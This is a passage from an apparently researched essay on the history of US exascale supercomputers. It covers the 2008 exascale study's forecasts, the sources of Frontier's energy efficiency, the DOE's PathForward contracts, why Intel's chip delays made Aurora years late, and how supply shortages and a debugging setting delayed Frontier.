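The study named four obstacles: power, data movement, reliability and parallelism (dividing the work among enough arithmetic units). Kogge and Dally (2022) reviewed their predictions in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, six months after Frontier's HPL run. They found that power and data movement had been as serious as the group feared, but reliability had been less serious, and chip designers had hidden much of the parallelism from programmers.

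Power was the obstacle that set the date. The low-voltage chips that the strawman design relied on never became standard. A 2014 ASCAC panel that included Kogge, Dally and Geist wrote that ordinary silicon needs more than 0.55 to 0.6 volts to work both reliably and fast at room temperature. For decades, voltage had fallen as transistors shrank, a pattern called Dennard scaling, but Kogge and Dally found that it was no longer falling. Designers had to save power through the way they arranged the chips.

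Moving data from memory took too much power. JASON calculated that fetching one 64-bit number from memory for each operation would take 1.3 gigawatts at exascale with the parts of 2013, and 320 megawatts with those of 2020. Both figures far exceed 20 megawatts, so programs have to reuse numbers that are already on the chip. Kogge and Dally report that the energy per operation on HPL fell more than a hundredfold after 2008, but that memory capacity per unit of speed fell by more than a factor of ten, and memory bandwidth per unit of speed by more than a factor of three. They call the gains in memory over Roadrunner, the first petaflop/s machine, "miserable", and conclude that Frontier met the exascale goals for programs dominated by arithmetic but not for those limited by memory. Geist similarly says that Frontier "kicks the can down the road".

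**Reliability.** Long computations periodically save a copy of their memory, called a checkpoint, and restart from the last one after a failure. Geist recalled that experts who extrapolated from 2009 error rates expected an exascale machine to fail before it could finish saving a checkpoint. In 2013, JASON crudely projected tens of minutes between interruptions unless engineers worked hard on the problem. Some of the alarm rested on bad arithmetic. The *Exascale Research* white paper, in an extract published in insideHPC's *New Whitepaper* (2011), assumed 0.001 failures per processor socket per year and projected failures every few minutes in a machine with a million sockets. That rate gives a thousand failures a year, or about one every nine hours.

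Failures did become more frequent, according to the Oak Ridge facility, but fast permanent storage inside each Frontier node cut the time to save a checkpoint from minutes to seconds. The target was an average of six hours between failures that stop an application. Kogge and Dally list "reliability not a show-stopper" among the things the study missed.

**Parallelism.** Clock speeds had stopped rising, so an exaflop/s required about a billion simultaneous operations. In 2009, large programs typically ran fewer than 10,000 operations in parallel, and the record was about 100,000. The estimate of a billion proved accurate, but programmers don't handle it directly. Each GPU manages 1,000 to 10,000 parallel operations internally, so a Frontier user divides a problem among thousands of nodes and tens of thousands of GPUs. JASON had expected up to a million nodes, but Frontier has 9,408. Programmers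 still had to rewrite software. Kogge and Dally include new programming models among the things they missed, although Geist says that exascale needed no new programming paradigm.

### Where the efficiency came from

Most of the hardware changes aimed to reduce the energy spent on each operation's overhead. In a conventional processor, fetching, scheduling and reordering instructions uses a lot of energy. A GPU applies each instruction to many numbers at once, which spreads that energy over more arithmetic, and runs at a lower clock speed. Titan adopted this approach early, when its success was uncertain. Doug Kothe, the Exascale Computing Project's director, said in the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *The Road to Exascale* (2021) that he did not think "the whole community bought into it".

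Geist's slides show the effect across four generations of Oak Ridge machines. The power needed for an exaflop/s of theoretical peak fell about two-hundredfold in twelve years. Jaguar, from 2009, had no GPUs and would have needed 3,043 megawatts. Titan had one GPU per processor and would have needed 330 megawatts, Summit had three and would have needed 65, and Frontier has four and needs about 15.

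The strawman also used many simple cores, but each had only four arithmetic units, and Kogge and Dally say that the design "didn't go far enough". Commercial GPUs used a single instruction to control far wider groups of arithmetic units. The study group also failed to foresee that designers would mix processors and GPUs in one node.

The study did predict stacked memory, which reduced the energy needed to move data. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place them beside the processor, so data travels a few millimeters over many parallel wires instead of crossing a circuit board. Each Frontier GPU has eight of these stacks, and the Oak Ridge facility credits them with a tenfold increase in the system's data transfer speed.

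Larger nodes saved energy in the network. The strawman had about 224,000 nodes, each with its own network connections. In their 2022 comparison, Kogge and Dally blamed its "too many endpoints" for much of the power lost to moving data. Frontier has about one twenty-fourth as many nodes. AMD could build such powerful nodes partly because it joined several smaller chips in one package, which gets around the limit on the size of chip a factory can print. Better cooling also helped. The strawman allowed 150 watts for each chip with its memory and 120 kilowatts for each rack, whereas Frontier's designers used water cooling and could plan for up to 400 kilowatts per cabinet. Kogge and Dally had not expected anyone to be able to cool 500-watt chips.

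### What the government's research contracts bought

The DOE followed FastForward and DesignForward with a third research program for chip and computer makers, PathForward. According to the Oak Ridge facility, the Department spent more than $300 million on six companies over eight years to improve reliability and cut the power needed for an exaflop/s to 20 megawatts. The sums were small at first. R&D World's *AMD awarded $12.6 million by U.S. Department of Energy* (2012) reports that AMD's first award was up to $9.6 million for processors and up to $3 million for memory. PathForward was much bigger, with six contracts worth $258 million, according to the Exascale Computing Project.

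AMD said in an announcement reposted by NikKTech that its PathForward work would cover processor and GPU design, memory systems, the integration of components, and fast links between them. Frontier's nodes improved on earlier ones in those areas. The efficiency ranking published with the TOP500 suggests that AMD's chips were a real advance. Geist notes that the top system in the November 2021 ranking reached 39 gigaflops per watt, and that Frontier's test system reached 62 six months later.

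It is much harder to tell how much of that improvement came from government funding. The Exascale Computing Project's *Non-Proprietary Companion to the Q1 CY2021 PathForward Final Assessment* says the program met its goals of preparing American industry to supply exascale systems and making it more competitive. But the laboratories that ran the program wrote this assessment, and it leaves out the companies' proprietary results. Geist calls Frontier proof of success. His slides credit GPUs with a "significant part" of the efficiency gains and the contracts with a further reduction, but give no figures for either.

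Companies were also improving GPUs for other customers. ASCAC wrote in 2014 that American industry could have the technology for exascale by the early 2020s "based largely on" commercial progress, and that government money was necessary to make such machines truly productive. Several of the panel's members worked for companies that might receive the money, so they had little reason to play down the need for it. Summit also supports the commercial explanation, because it was more than six times as efficient as Titan and was already running in 2018, when the largest of the three programs had barely begun. The contracts probably helped AMD build the chips for Frontier, but the evidence doesn't show how long AMD would have taken without them.

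### Could a larger Summit have reached an exaflop in 2018?

Kogge and Dally call Summit "An Exascale 'Could Have Been'". A machine 6.7 times its size would have sustained about one exaflop/s on about 67 megawatts, the same power as the strawman. It would have performed slightly better than the strawman, because the strawman's exaflop/s was a theoretical peak and Summit's figure comes from the HPL benchmark. But Kogge and Dally scaled up only speed and power, and did not account for paying for the machine, housing it or connecting it.

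JASON put the typical budget for one of the DOE's largest computers at $100 million to $200 million. If Summit cost that much, 6.7 Summits would have cost between $670 million and $1.3 billion, before any bulk discount. Electricity would have added about $67 million a year, compared with $20 million at the 20-megawatt limit. The purchase price would have been several times the 2010 cap of $200 million, but not far from the DOE's 2013 estimate of $1 billion to $1.4 billion, or from the $1.8 billion that by 2018 it was ready to spend on exascale machines. The DOE eventually relaxed the price cap, but by then it had also waited for better chips.

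The building would have been a bigger problem. To house Frontier, Oak Ridge emptied Titan's old data center, cleared 30 offices and 8 laboratories, and installed 40 megawatts of power and cooling (Whitt 2022, *Update on Exascale Systems*). The hall was still bare in August 2019 and ready only in time for the cabinets in 2021. An enlarged Summit would have needed two-thirds more power and about 1,700 cabinets, compared with Frontier's 74. Even at half of Frontier's floor space per cabinet, they would have covered about 46,000 square feet, and the hall has only 20,000. The power supply would also have had to handle sudden jumps in demand. One large run on Frontier raised power use by 20 megawatts in under five seconds. A new site could have solved all of this, but work on it would have had to start around 2015, before anyone had measured how efficient Summit's chips were.

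The network is the most doubtful part. Summit has 4,608 nodes, so the larger version would have had about 31,000, with some 185,000 GPUs. Oak Ridge had run machines with 18,688 nodes, so the node count alone was not unreasonable. But Summit's network is a non-blocking fat tree, which lets every node communicate with every other at full speed, and its cost per node rises with size because it needs extra layers of switches. A cheaper layout, like the one Frontier uses, would have been the obvious alternative. Efficiency would also have fallen with size, as it did between Frontier's test system and the full machine, so an exaflop/s would probably have taken more than 67 megawatts. The whole machine would also have had to run without a serious failure for the hours that HPL takes.

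None of these problems rules out an exascale machine in 2018, but it would probably have cost around a billion dollars, needed its own building and drawn at least 70 megawatts, and it might have been slow to become stable. Japan had a similar option two years later and built the smaller Fugaku instead.

The technology for an exaflop/s was available in 2018, but not within the limits on power and budget. Ordering earlier could hardly have gotten the DOE a machine within the power limit much sooner. In November 2021, the most efficient machine of any size on the public list reached 39 gigaflops per watt, and nobody publicly showed the 50 needed for an exaflop/s at 20 megawatts until Frontier's own hardware did in May 2022. A looser power limit would have allowed an earlier date, and the DOE eventually accepted a looser limit for Aurora, which draws almost twice the original 20 megawatts.

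## Why did Aurora arrive years late?

Aurora was late even though the DOE accepted a looser power limit for it. The machine passed one exaflop/s in May 2024, two years after Frontier and more than five years after the date in its original contract. Intel twice planned Aurora around chips that its factories could not yet make, and the machine had no other source of chips. The DOE also changed its order in 2017, from a machine with a peak of 180 petaflop/s to one more than five times as fast.

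The table lists what Intel and the DOE promised at each stage.

| Stage | Promised date | Promised speed | Main chip | Reason for the change | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Delivery in 2018 | 180 petaflop/s peak | Knights Hill | (first promise) | $200 million |
| September 2017 | Delivery in early 2021 | Over 1 exaflop/s | Not yet named | Knights Hill late; DOE wanted exascale | Under revision |
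| March 2019 | 2021 | At least 1 exaflop/s sustained | Intel Xe GPU | Same plan, now with a contract | Over $500 million |
| April 2021 | Delivery in 2022 | At least 1 exaflop/s | Ponte Vecchio, an Xe GPU | Intel's 7nm process 12 months late | Talks on a new delivery plan |
| Early 2022 | Installation in late 2022 | Over 2 exaflop/s peak | Ponte Vecchio, partly made by TSMC | More GPU delays | $300 million charge to Intel |

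### A chipmaker as prime contractor

Aurora came out of CORAL, a joint purchasing program of the Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore laboratories. According to *Argonne's Aurora Exascale Computer*, by project director Coghlan (2019), the laboratories asked for bids in 2014 and chose two. IBM and Nvidia would build Summit for Oak Ridge and Sierra for Livermore, and Intel and Cray would build Aurora for Argonne.

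In February 2015, the DOE's budget plan called for a system at Argonne in 2018 or 2019 with a peak of "more than 150 petaflops", HPCwire reported. Two months later, Intel and the DOE announced Aurora for 2018 with a peak of 180 petaflop/s, which left less slack than the budget plan. UChicago News reported that the DOE was investing $200 million and that Aurora would be open to all scientific users once commissioned in 2018.

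Intel's *Ushering in a New Era* (2015), the slides for the announcement, described a design with more than 50,000 nodes drawing 13 megawatts, with an option to increase performance to as much as 450 petaflop/s. Each node would have one Knights Hill chip, the third generation of Intel's Xeon Phi line. A Xeon Phi has many simple processor cores on one chip and needs no separate GPU. Intel would also supply the Omni-Path network and the file system software.

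Intel led the Aurora contract, with Cray as the subcontractor that would manufacture the cabinets and write much of the software. Companies that build whole systems, such as IBM and Cray, normally lead contracts for top national machines. The Next Platform noted in April 2015 that a chipmaker had won such a contract for the first time in over twenty years.

The contract also covered a smaller machine, Theta, with a peak of at least 8.5 petaflop/s. Intel and Cray delivered it in 2016, "well ahead of schedule" according to Coghlan. Theta used Knights Landing, the Xeon Phi generation before Knights Hill. Its early delivery shows that the two companies could work together when the chip was ready.

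### Knights Hill and the change of order

The first public sign of trouble came in June 2017, when insideHPC noticed that Aurora was missing from the DOE's budget request for fiscal year 2018 and was told that nobody had cancelled the contract. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel axes Knights Hill, plans a new microarchitecture for exascale* quotes the text that replaced it, which described how the Argonne project would "shift toward an advanced architecture" well suited to machine learning and capable of more than an exaflop. In September, Barbara Helland, who headed the DOE's computing research office, told its advisory committee that the Aurora due in 2021 would be an exascale machine, according to insideHPC's *With Exascale Looming, this is an Exciting Time for Computational Science* (2017).

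Under the new schedule, construction would start at the end of 2020, delivery would follow in the first quarter of 2021, and full acceptance would come in early 2022, according to the committee's slides as reported in *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be Americas First Exascale System* (Feldman, 2017). Slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2019), which runs Aurora, show an engineering contract to develop the new hardware and software, followed by a modification of the original build contract.

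Coghlan gives two reasons for the change. Knights Hill was late, and the DOE, which had just brought its exascale target forward to 2021, told Argonne to skip the 180-petaflop/s machine and go straight to exascale. Intel did not explain the chip's delay. Feldman suspected the manufacturing technology, because Knights Hill needed Intel's 10nm process, whose first chips were not due until 2018. He also thought Intel might have given priority to its AI chips or run into problems with the new version of Omni-Path. In November 2017 Intel cancelled Knights Hill and announced a new design made specifically for exascale.

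The 10nm explanation fits what happened later. According to the Deccan Herald, Intel delivered that process in 2019, several years late. A Knights Hill machine would therefore probably have been at least a year late even if everything else had gone well. The rest of the delay to 2021 came from the DOE's decision to buy a much bigger machine.

The new plan still depended on Intel's factories. It moved Aurora from a late process to its successor, 7nm, which Feldman expected in 2020. The DOE's review committee praised the "many novel technology choices" and saw "a credible path to success".

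Energy Secretary Rick Perry announced the revised contract at an event with Intel on March 18, 2019. The U.S. Department of Energy (2019) valued it at over $500 million and promised exascale computing by 2021. By the time of the announcement, Intel planned to pair ordinary Xeon processors with several GPUs in each node, and HPE's Slingshot network, developed by Cray, had replaced Omni-Path. That August, Coghlan specified a sustained speed of at least one exaflop/s at 64-bit precision. After a "winding road", she told her audience, "We are on track."

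### The 7nm delay

In May 2020 the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2020) still gave 2021 as Aurora's arrival year. On July 23 Intel disclosed that its 7nm process would be 12 months late. Its chief executive, Robert Swan, gave little explanation except that too few of the chips made with the process worked. Ponte Vecchio, the GPU Intel had designed for Aurora, was meant to be the first product made with that process.

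Reports differed on how long the GPU would be delayed. insideHPC reported six months, and Data Center Dynamics a year or more. Swan indicated that the GPU would ship in late 2021 or early 2022, and that outside factories might make its key component. Data Center Dynamics also reported that Paul Dabbar, the DOE's under secretary for science, had confirmed that Aurora was behind schedule and that Frontier would come first. He had "a good degree of confidence" that Aurora would follow soon after. By April 2021 the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2021) had changed Aurora's delivery date to 2022.

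Outsourcing some of the chip production weakened one of the arguments for choosing Intel, which was that Aurora's chips would be made in America. The company had pledged to make three kinds of chips for Aurora in Oregon, Arizona and New Mexico, and the DOE had presented the order as an answer to China's progress in computing. Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, who helps compile the TOP500 list, told the Deccan Herald that American manufacture was "part of the story they were trying to sell". Intel eventually used its own 7nm process for only certain parts of the GPU and had Taiwan's TSMC make others, according to The Register's *Aurora exascale supercomputer lead leaves Intel for Samsung* (2022).

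### Why one late process could stop the machine

Almost all of Aurora's arithmetic happens on its GPUs. In *Aurora*, Allen, Anchell and colleagues (2025) report that one GPU multiplied matrices at 29.2 teraflop/s and one CPU at 2.9. Each node has six GPUs and two CPUs, so the GPUs supply about 97 percent of its matrix-multiplication speed. If Intel had delivered everything except the GPUs on time, Argonne would have had a machine with about 3 percent of that speed.

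Aurora's GPU, Ponte Vecchio, was hard to make. It contains over 100 billion transistors, spread over many small pieces of silicon (tiles) that are made on several process nodes and combined in one package. Intel can't finish a GPU until every type of tile is ready. Splitting the chip into tiles helped by letting Intel send some of them to TSMC and keep the rest. But engineers design each tile for a particular factory's process, so moving one means reworking and testing it again.

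Intel also had little experience with this kind of product. *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025) describes Ponte Vecchio as the company's first discrete GPU mainly for data centers, and the accompanying processor as its first Xeon with high-bandwidth memory in the package. Aurora was the first large system to use oneAPI, Intel's programming software for GPUs. A delay in any of these could have held up the others, because the teams needed working hardware to finish the software.

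Relying on a single source of GPUs doesn't fully explain Aurora's delay, because Summit had no backup GPU design either. But Nvidia, which supplied Summit's GPUs, already had a line of data center GPUs in wide use and a new one nearly ready, whereas Intel was developing Aurora's GPU, the manufacturing process and the machine at the same time. Intel was also the prime contractor, so there was no systems company between it and the DOE with a commercial reason to look for another chip.

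### What the Department could have done

After July 2020, the DOE could have cancelled the contract, asked Intel to use another company's GPUs, bought a machine with AMD chips, or waited.

Cancelling Aurora and starting again would probably not have saved time. The original CORAL purchase allowed four years from the request for bids in 2014 to delivery in 2018. A new competition starting in late 2020 and moving at the same pace would have produced a machine in late 2024, some months after Aurora passed an exaflop/s.

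Addison Snell, head of the market research firm Intersect360 Research, told insideHPC in August 2020 that the DOE should insist on delivery in mid-2021, even if that meant Intel had to buy Nvidia's GPUs. He said Intel had "unleashed a plague of delays and decommitments" on its supercomputing customers and had used up its second chances. He also argued that if oneAPI worked across different makers' hardware, as Intel claimed, the brand of GPU should not matter to programmers.

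Karl Freund of Moor Insights & Strategy thought the swap would not work. He said the processors and GPUs were closely integrated in all three of the DOE's planned exascale machines. An Intel processor could connect to an Nvidia GPU only through PCIe, a standard interface, which he said would make the machine slower.

This objection looks weaker now than it did in 2020, because Aurora's GPUs connect to its processors through a newer, faster version of PCIe, according to Allen and colleagues' description of the finished machine. Snell's point about software holds up fairly well. Every science project preparing for Aurora aimed to write code that would run on Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware, mostly through software layers that hide the differences. But the boards would have needed a new design, with new power supplies and cooling, and Nvidia would have had to supply tens of thousands of GPUs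 within about a year. Delivery in mid-2021 was not realistic with any company's chips.

AMD chips would have been the safest choice technically. AMD was already supplying Frontier and El Capitan, and Argonne could have ordered a near copy of one of them. But then all three of the DOE's exascale machines would have depended on one chip designer, whose chips were made in Taiwan. Freund thought this was why Intel had been given its second chance. The DOE "has never liked to put all of our eggs in one basket", he said, and it also wanted to preserve competition among American suppliers.

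The 2017 budget text supports him. It required Argonne's machine to be "architecturally diverse" from Oak Ridge's, and the DOE wrote that before choosing AMD for Frontier. Its policy of buying different designs would therefore have favored Intel whichever company had won at Oak Ridge.

Bob Sorensen of Hyperion Research, another market research firm, defended the delay, saying that if every new machine came in exactly on schedule, people should ask whether the laboratories were taking enough risks. His colleague Steve Conway said a shipment in late 2021 or in 2022 would not be "a major delay". Rick Stevens, who leads computing research at Argonne, had argued in 2019 that new technology such as Ponte Vecchio was a risk worth taking. insideHPC considered the lenient view a minority one and quoted a source who said a senior DOE official had "never been so angry".

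Sorensen's argument is a good reason for the DOE to spread risks across several machines, but Aurora's plan put many risks in one machine and made one company responsible for most of them. The DOE chose to wait for Aurora, and it could accept these risks partly because it was also buying Frontier and El Capitan, which limited the damage to the national program, though not to Argonne.

### From the charge to the first users

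The wait was longer than Intel said it would be. The Next Platform dates another Ponte Vecchio delay to October 2021. Around the end of that year, Intel booked a one-off charge against Intel Federal, the subsidiary that held the contract. The Next Platform put the charge at $300 million and complained that Intel had "danced around" the explanation. AnandTech's *Intel Reports Q4 2021 and FY 2021 Earnings* linked it to Aurora and interpreted it as a penalty, in effect a partial refund to the government. In early 2022, Robert Wisniewski, Intel's technical lead for Aurora, left for Samsung, and Intel told The Register that it was still "on track" to deliver that year.

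Aurora missed that date too. In May 2023 Intel announced that it had delivered more than 10,000 of the 10,624 blades, the boards that each hold one node. The original plan was for early 2021, so the 12-month delay of the 7nm process accounts for less than half of the slip of more than two years.

The GPUs on the blades were slower than Intel had planned. In October 2021 the plan was for more than 9,000 nodes with GPUs rated at 45 teraflop/s each, and Intel later raised the rating of the standalone GPU to 52. The GPUs in Aurora run at 31.5 teraflop/s. Allen and colleagues report that each GPU can do 32,768 operations per clock cycle, so 52 teraflop/s needs its top speed of 1.6 gigahertz, and 31.5 teraflop/s means running at about 0.96 gigahertz. By their figures, six GPUs at 500 watts each and two processors at 350 watts each already use 3.7 of the 4 kilowatts that a blade can draw continuously.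 The Next Platform concluded that Intel had slowed the GPUs because of heat and added nodes until the total peak was just over 2 exaflop/s.

The Next Platform expected these blades to reach between 1.31 and 1.41 exaflop/s on HPL by November 2023. Aurora scored 0.585 exaflop/s on that month's TOP500 list, using about half the system. In May 2024 it reached 1.012 exaflop/s on 87 percent of its nodes, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne's Aurora supercomputer breaks exascale barrier* (2024). It has not improved on that score since.

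Aurora took about a year to go from a nearly complete set of blades to one exaflop/s, compared with about six months for Frontier. Aurora had many more GPUs than Frontier and the largest Slingshot network anyone had built, with nearly 85,000 network connections and 5,600 switches. A single Aurora node reaches 145 teraflop/s on HPL when running alone, but the nodes in the record run averaged about 110. At that average, Aurora needed more than 9,100 working nodes to pass an exaflop/s, so it had only about 1,500 to spare.

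Allen and colleagues write that failure rates rise faster than the number of parts, and that Aurora's failure rates are similar to those of recent large AI training clusters. Argonne and Intel built an automated system that logs every failure, attempts repairs in place and decides when a component needs replacing. It also tests idle nodes for silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error.

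Aurora opened to its general users on January 27, 2025.

### How late, and what Argonne got

The 2015 promise was for delivery in 2018, which The Next Platform took to mean the end of that year. Counting from then, the delay was about four and a half years to the delivery of most of the blades, five years and four months to one exaflop/s, and just over six years to general use. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024) lists Aurora as deployed in 2023, which implies a delay close to the shortest of these, although Aurora had not yet passed an exaflop/s when that year ended.

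The 2017 plan moved Aurora's delivery back a little over two years, from the end of 2018 to early 2021, and later delays added a little over two more. About a year of the first delay was probably unavoidable because of the 10nm process, and the rest came from ordering a larger machine. The later delays were a failure to deliver what the contract specified.

Aurora's theoretical peak of 1.980 exaflop/s is 11 times the 180 petaflop/s promised in the original contract. The Next Platform points out that this is about twice the improvement Moore's law would have given over the same time, assuming a doubling every two years. Aurora also draws three times as much power as the machine originally contracted.

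But other buyers' machines improved about as much. Frontier's peak was about ten times that of Summit, which arrived three years earlier. Argonne replaces its largest machine roughly every six years, judging by the gap between Mira, its 2012 machine, and the planned 2018 delivery of the first Aurora. If Intel had delivered on time, Argonne would have been due another machine in about 2024, and at the pace of Summit and Frontier it would have been exascale. So the delay left Argonne without the planned 180-petaflop/s machine, which the DOE did not have to pay for, and did not really give the laboratory a faster computer in the end.

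The final price is unclear because neither Intel nor the DOE has published the settlement. The contract was worth over $500 million. The Next Platform guessed that Argonne might pay only about $200 million, the price of the 2015 machine, if the whole $300 million charge went back to the government. However, such a charge can also cover a company's own extra costs. Even at $500 million, the cost per petaflop/s of peak speed was about $250,000, compared with $1.1 million in the 2015 contract.

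Aurora draws 38.7 megawatts on HPL, compared with 13 in the 2015 plan. At Geist's rate of $1 million per megawatt, its electricity would cost about $39 million a year.

### What scientists used in the meantime

Aurora was meant to replace Mira, a 10-petaflop/s IBM machine from 2012. The DOE had bought Theta as a bridge between them, but at its initial size it was a little slower than Mira. Theta served as Argonne's main new machine for years longer than intended, while Oak Ridge's users had Summit, which was more than twenty times as fast. Argonne later bought an AI supercomputer with AMD and Nvidia chips from HPE "while waiting for Intel", in the words of a headline in The Register.

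Researchers preparing software for Aurora worked on substitute hardware. In 2019 the available test hardware was 20 nodes whose Intel processors had small built-in graphics units, the kind found in ordinary PCs. The 19 projects in Argonne's Early Science Program, which prepares applications for a new machine, spent six years using test hardware and unfinished versions of oneAPI, whose faults they helped Intel find. This work helped Intel and later users, but the researchers went a long time without the real GPU.

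The Exascale Computing Project finished in 2023, under budget and ahead of schedule according to the DOE. Software teams first got access to Aurora late that year. Fifteen of the project's application teams had worked with Argonne to prepare for the machine, but only a few could measure their final performance on it. Allen and colleagues report results for three of these teams, whose applications improved on their baselines by factors of 84 to 277.

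The Early Science teams also lost their head start. Coghlan's 2019 plan would have given them three months of dedicated access before other users, as a reward for years of preparation. They got access for their main calculations in January 2025, at the same time as everyone else.

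## How late was Frontier?

Frontier was about three months behind its own schedule. Its last cabinet reached Oak Ridge in October 2021 instead of July, and the laboratory opened the machine to all users in April 2023 instead of January. The trade press nevertheless called Frontier "on time" in 2022. It was seven years late when measured against the date DARPA had asked about.

### What the DOE and Oak Ridge promised

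On May 7, 2019, the U.S. Department of Energy (2019) announced a contract with Cray, worth more than $600 million, to build Frontier, a computer of more than 1.5 exaflop/s. The department planned delivery in 2021 and expected Frontier to be "the world's most powerful computer" when it debuted that year. Acceptance would follow in 2022, according to Oak Ridge Today. The price also covered technology development, several smaller early systems and years of support. HPE bought Cray later in 2019 and took over the work.

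The 1.5 exaflop/s target was almost certainly a theoretical peak, since Whitt, who directed the Frontier project, lists it in his slides beside the peaks of Oak Ridge's earlier machines. Frontier's peak of 2 exaflop/s meets that target, but its best HPL score of 1.353 exaflop/s does not.

The DOE's budget documents are hardly more precise. Their dated approvals are for the Exascale Computing Project, not for Frontier itself. The DOE's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* gives Frontier's deployment as calendar year 2021 and its full operations as fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023). Frontier met both dates, but the DOE uses "deployed" loosely. Its *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* lists Aurora as deployed in 2022, when Intel was still shipping the blades.

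Oak Ridge worked to a tighter schedule than any of these. It planned to have Frontier delivered and installed by July 2021.

### A shortage of ordinary parts

The pandemic reached the project in March 2020. Construction crews kept working on the data center, and the factory in Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, changed its procedures and stayed open. The parts shortage came later, and by the end of 2020, according to Whitt's slides, many suppliers were adding 6 to 12 months to their delivery times.

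Frontier has about 60 million parts of 685 different types. The shortage affected 167 of those types, totaling more than 2 million parts from dozens of suppliers. Twelve of the missing types stopped HPE from building even the first cabinet, and fifteen delayed AMD's GPU cards.

The main difficulty was that HPE could not find voltage regulators, bolts, gaskets and the oscillators that supply a circuit's timing signal. Processors and GPUs were less of a problem because the team had ordered most of them early and used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. Scott Atchley, who led the hardware evaluation for Frontier, learned of the shortage in May 2021 on a visit to the factory. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, he saw the first three racks and heard that production was going well. Then the plant manager took him aside and showed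 him a list of about 150 essential parts that nobody knew how to get.

HPE and AMD assigned 15 people to look for parts full time. Suppliers were breaking delivery promises every week, so the team called each one at least weekly. They bought small quantities of components from warehouses and other companies, including competitors, and HPE redesigned some of its systems to avoid the scarcest parts. The number of part types in short supply fell from 167 on April 30 to 69 a week later, and to 28 by early June.

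By mid-July the main obstacle was a shortage of oscillators for the blades of the Slingshot network. HPE had enough for 63 of the 74 cabinets and took another three weeks to find the roughly 8,000 more it needed. Those 63 cabinets would have held 8,064 nodes. At the per-node speed of Frontier's first exascale run, they would have reached about 0.96 exaflop/s, just under one exaflop/s.

The delivery date moved from July to August and then to September. The first cabinet arrived on September 24, 2021, and the last on October 18. An Oak Ridge statement republished by Hall (2022), in *Frontier supercomputer debuts as world’s fastest, breaking exascale barrier*, gives November as the end of delivery, as insideHPC did, possibly because it counts equipment other than the cabinets. Whitt estimated that supply problems delayed the project by about three months, which matches the gap between July and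 October.

### Seven months from the last cabinet to an exaflop

HPE had tested each node briefly at the factory, but the whole system first ran together at Oak Ridge, after technicians had connected 81,000 cables. With so many new parts, some were bound to fail as soon as the power came on, and one failure could stop a job that used the entire machine.

The team repaired hardware and updated software by day and ran HPL at night. HPL was needed for the ranking, but it was also useful for finding faults, because the nodes exchange results throughout the calculation and one slow GPU holds up all the others. Engineers ran the benchmark on every node and replaced any GPU that lagged.

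The Frontier team had hoped to have the machine ready by November 2021, but the date slipped to December and then January. Much of the work went into tuning Slingshot across the 74 cabinets. In February 2022, Whitt told the laboratory's director that at its current pace the team would miss the May TOP500 list. Executives from HPE and AMD met the team in Houston, and about 50 engineers and other experts then worked on the machine in 16-hour shifts, seven days a week.

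On May 13, the deadline for submitting scores, Frontier's best result was 614 petaflop/s. That was enough for first place, since Fugaku's score was about 440, but it was far below an exaflop/s. Replacing processors and adjusting the code no longer helped.

Power consumption normally rises sharply at the start of an HPL run, stays high and tapers off at the end. The clue was that Frontier's rose and then collapsed every four minutes, but only when all the nodes ran together. Phil Roth, a performance analyst, plotted the messages between processors and found that those from high-numbered senders took longer to handle. A software library's debugging option, switched on by default, made each recipient search a list from the beginning to find the sender.

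Such a search takes longer as the list grows. On a 128-node test system, the list would have been about one-seventieth as long as on Frontier, so small-scale testing would probably not have exposed the problem. The team turned the option off, and the next run, early on May 26, reached 939.8 petaflop/s, 53 percent more than the score two weeks earlier.

Frontier still crashed during runs, sometimes within minutes and sometimes after more than two hours. On May 27, 2022, a run on 9,248 nodes finished at 1.102 exaflop/s. The TOP500 published the result three days later, so its compilers must have accepted a score two weeks after the deadline. If they had refused, Frontier would have entered the list at 0.614 exaflop/s, and the list would have shown no exascale computer until at least November.

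### From the benchmark to useful work

An HPL run takes only a few hours, but scientists need the machine to work every day. In October 2022, Whitt said that the average time between failures on a system of Frontier's size was "hours, it's not days", according to insideHPC's *Frontier Testing and Tuning Problems Downplayed by Oak Ridge* (2022). His team was checking that the failures had no worrying pattern. Data Center Dynamics' *Frontier supercomputer suffering daily hardware failures during testing* reports that some of the trouble involved AMD's GPUs and mentions earlier reports of Slingshot problems lasting from late 2021 into spring 2022. Whitt considered all this typical of a new machine. He had a reason to play down the problems, but the project's own target was only six hours between failures that stop an application.

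A few teams got results on Frontier long before it opened for general use, after preparing on Crusher, a small test system with the same hardware. By July 2022, nine months after the last cabinet arrived, the materials program LSMS had simulated about a million atoms on 8,192 of Frontier's nodes. It ran about eight times as fast as on Summit, close to the ratio of the two machines' HPL scores, although part of that gain came from better software. In November 2022 the WarpX team, which simulates particle accelerators, won the Gordon Bell Prize with work done on Frontier. insideHPC's *Frontier supercomputer* (2023) describes a nuclear reactor simulation, also on 8,192 nodes, run while Oak Ridge was still preparing the machine for general use.

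Full access took longer. In March 2022, Oak Ridge promised "full user operations" on January 1, 2023, according to insideHPC's *Oak Ridge* (2022), and Whitt said that some early users would get in that summer to help "harden the system", as ExecutiveGov reported. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2023 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2024) gives April 5, 2023, as the date Frontier entered production. Frontier must have passed acceptance between June 2022 and that date, possibly later than 2022, the year expected in the contract. Its main storage system, Orion, entered production on the same day, so the compute nodes may not have been the only cause of the wait.

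Oak Ridge needed seven months to get from Frontier's last cabinet to an exaflop/s, and another ten to open the machine to all users. On Summit, the second step took about seven months, from first place on the TOP500 list in June 2018 to production on January 1, 2019. Aurora took about a year to get from a nearly complete set of blades to an exaflop/s, and another eight months to reach general use. The totals are fairly close, at about 17 and a half months for Frontier and 20 for Aurora.

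Oak Ridge seems to have estimated this stage correctly. It had planned to finish installing Frontier in July 2021, about 18 months before January 2023, and the work took almost exactly that long. If January 2023 was also the target in the original plan, as the contract's expectation of acceptance in 2022 suggests, then the parts shortage accounts for the whole delay, and the schedule had in effect already allowed for the seven months of crashes and late nights.

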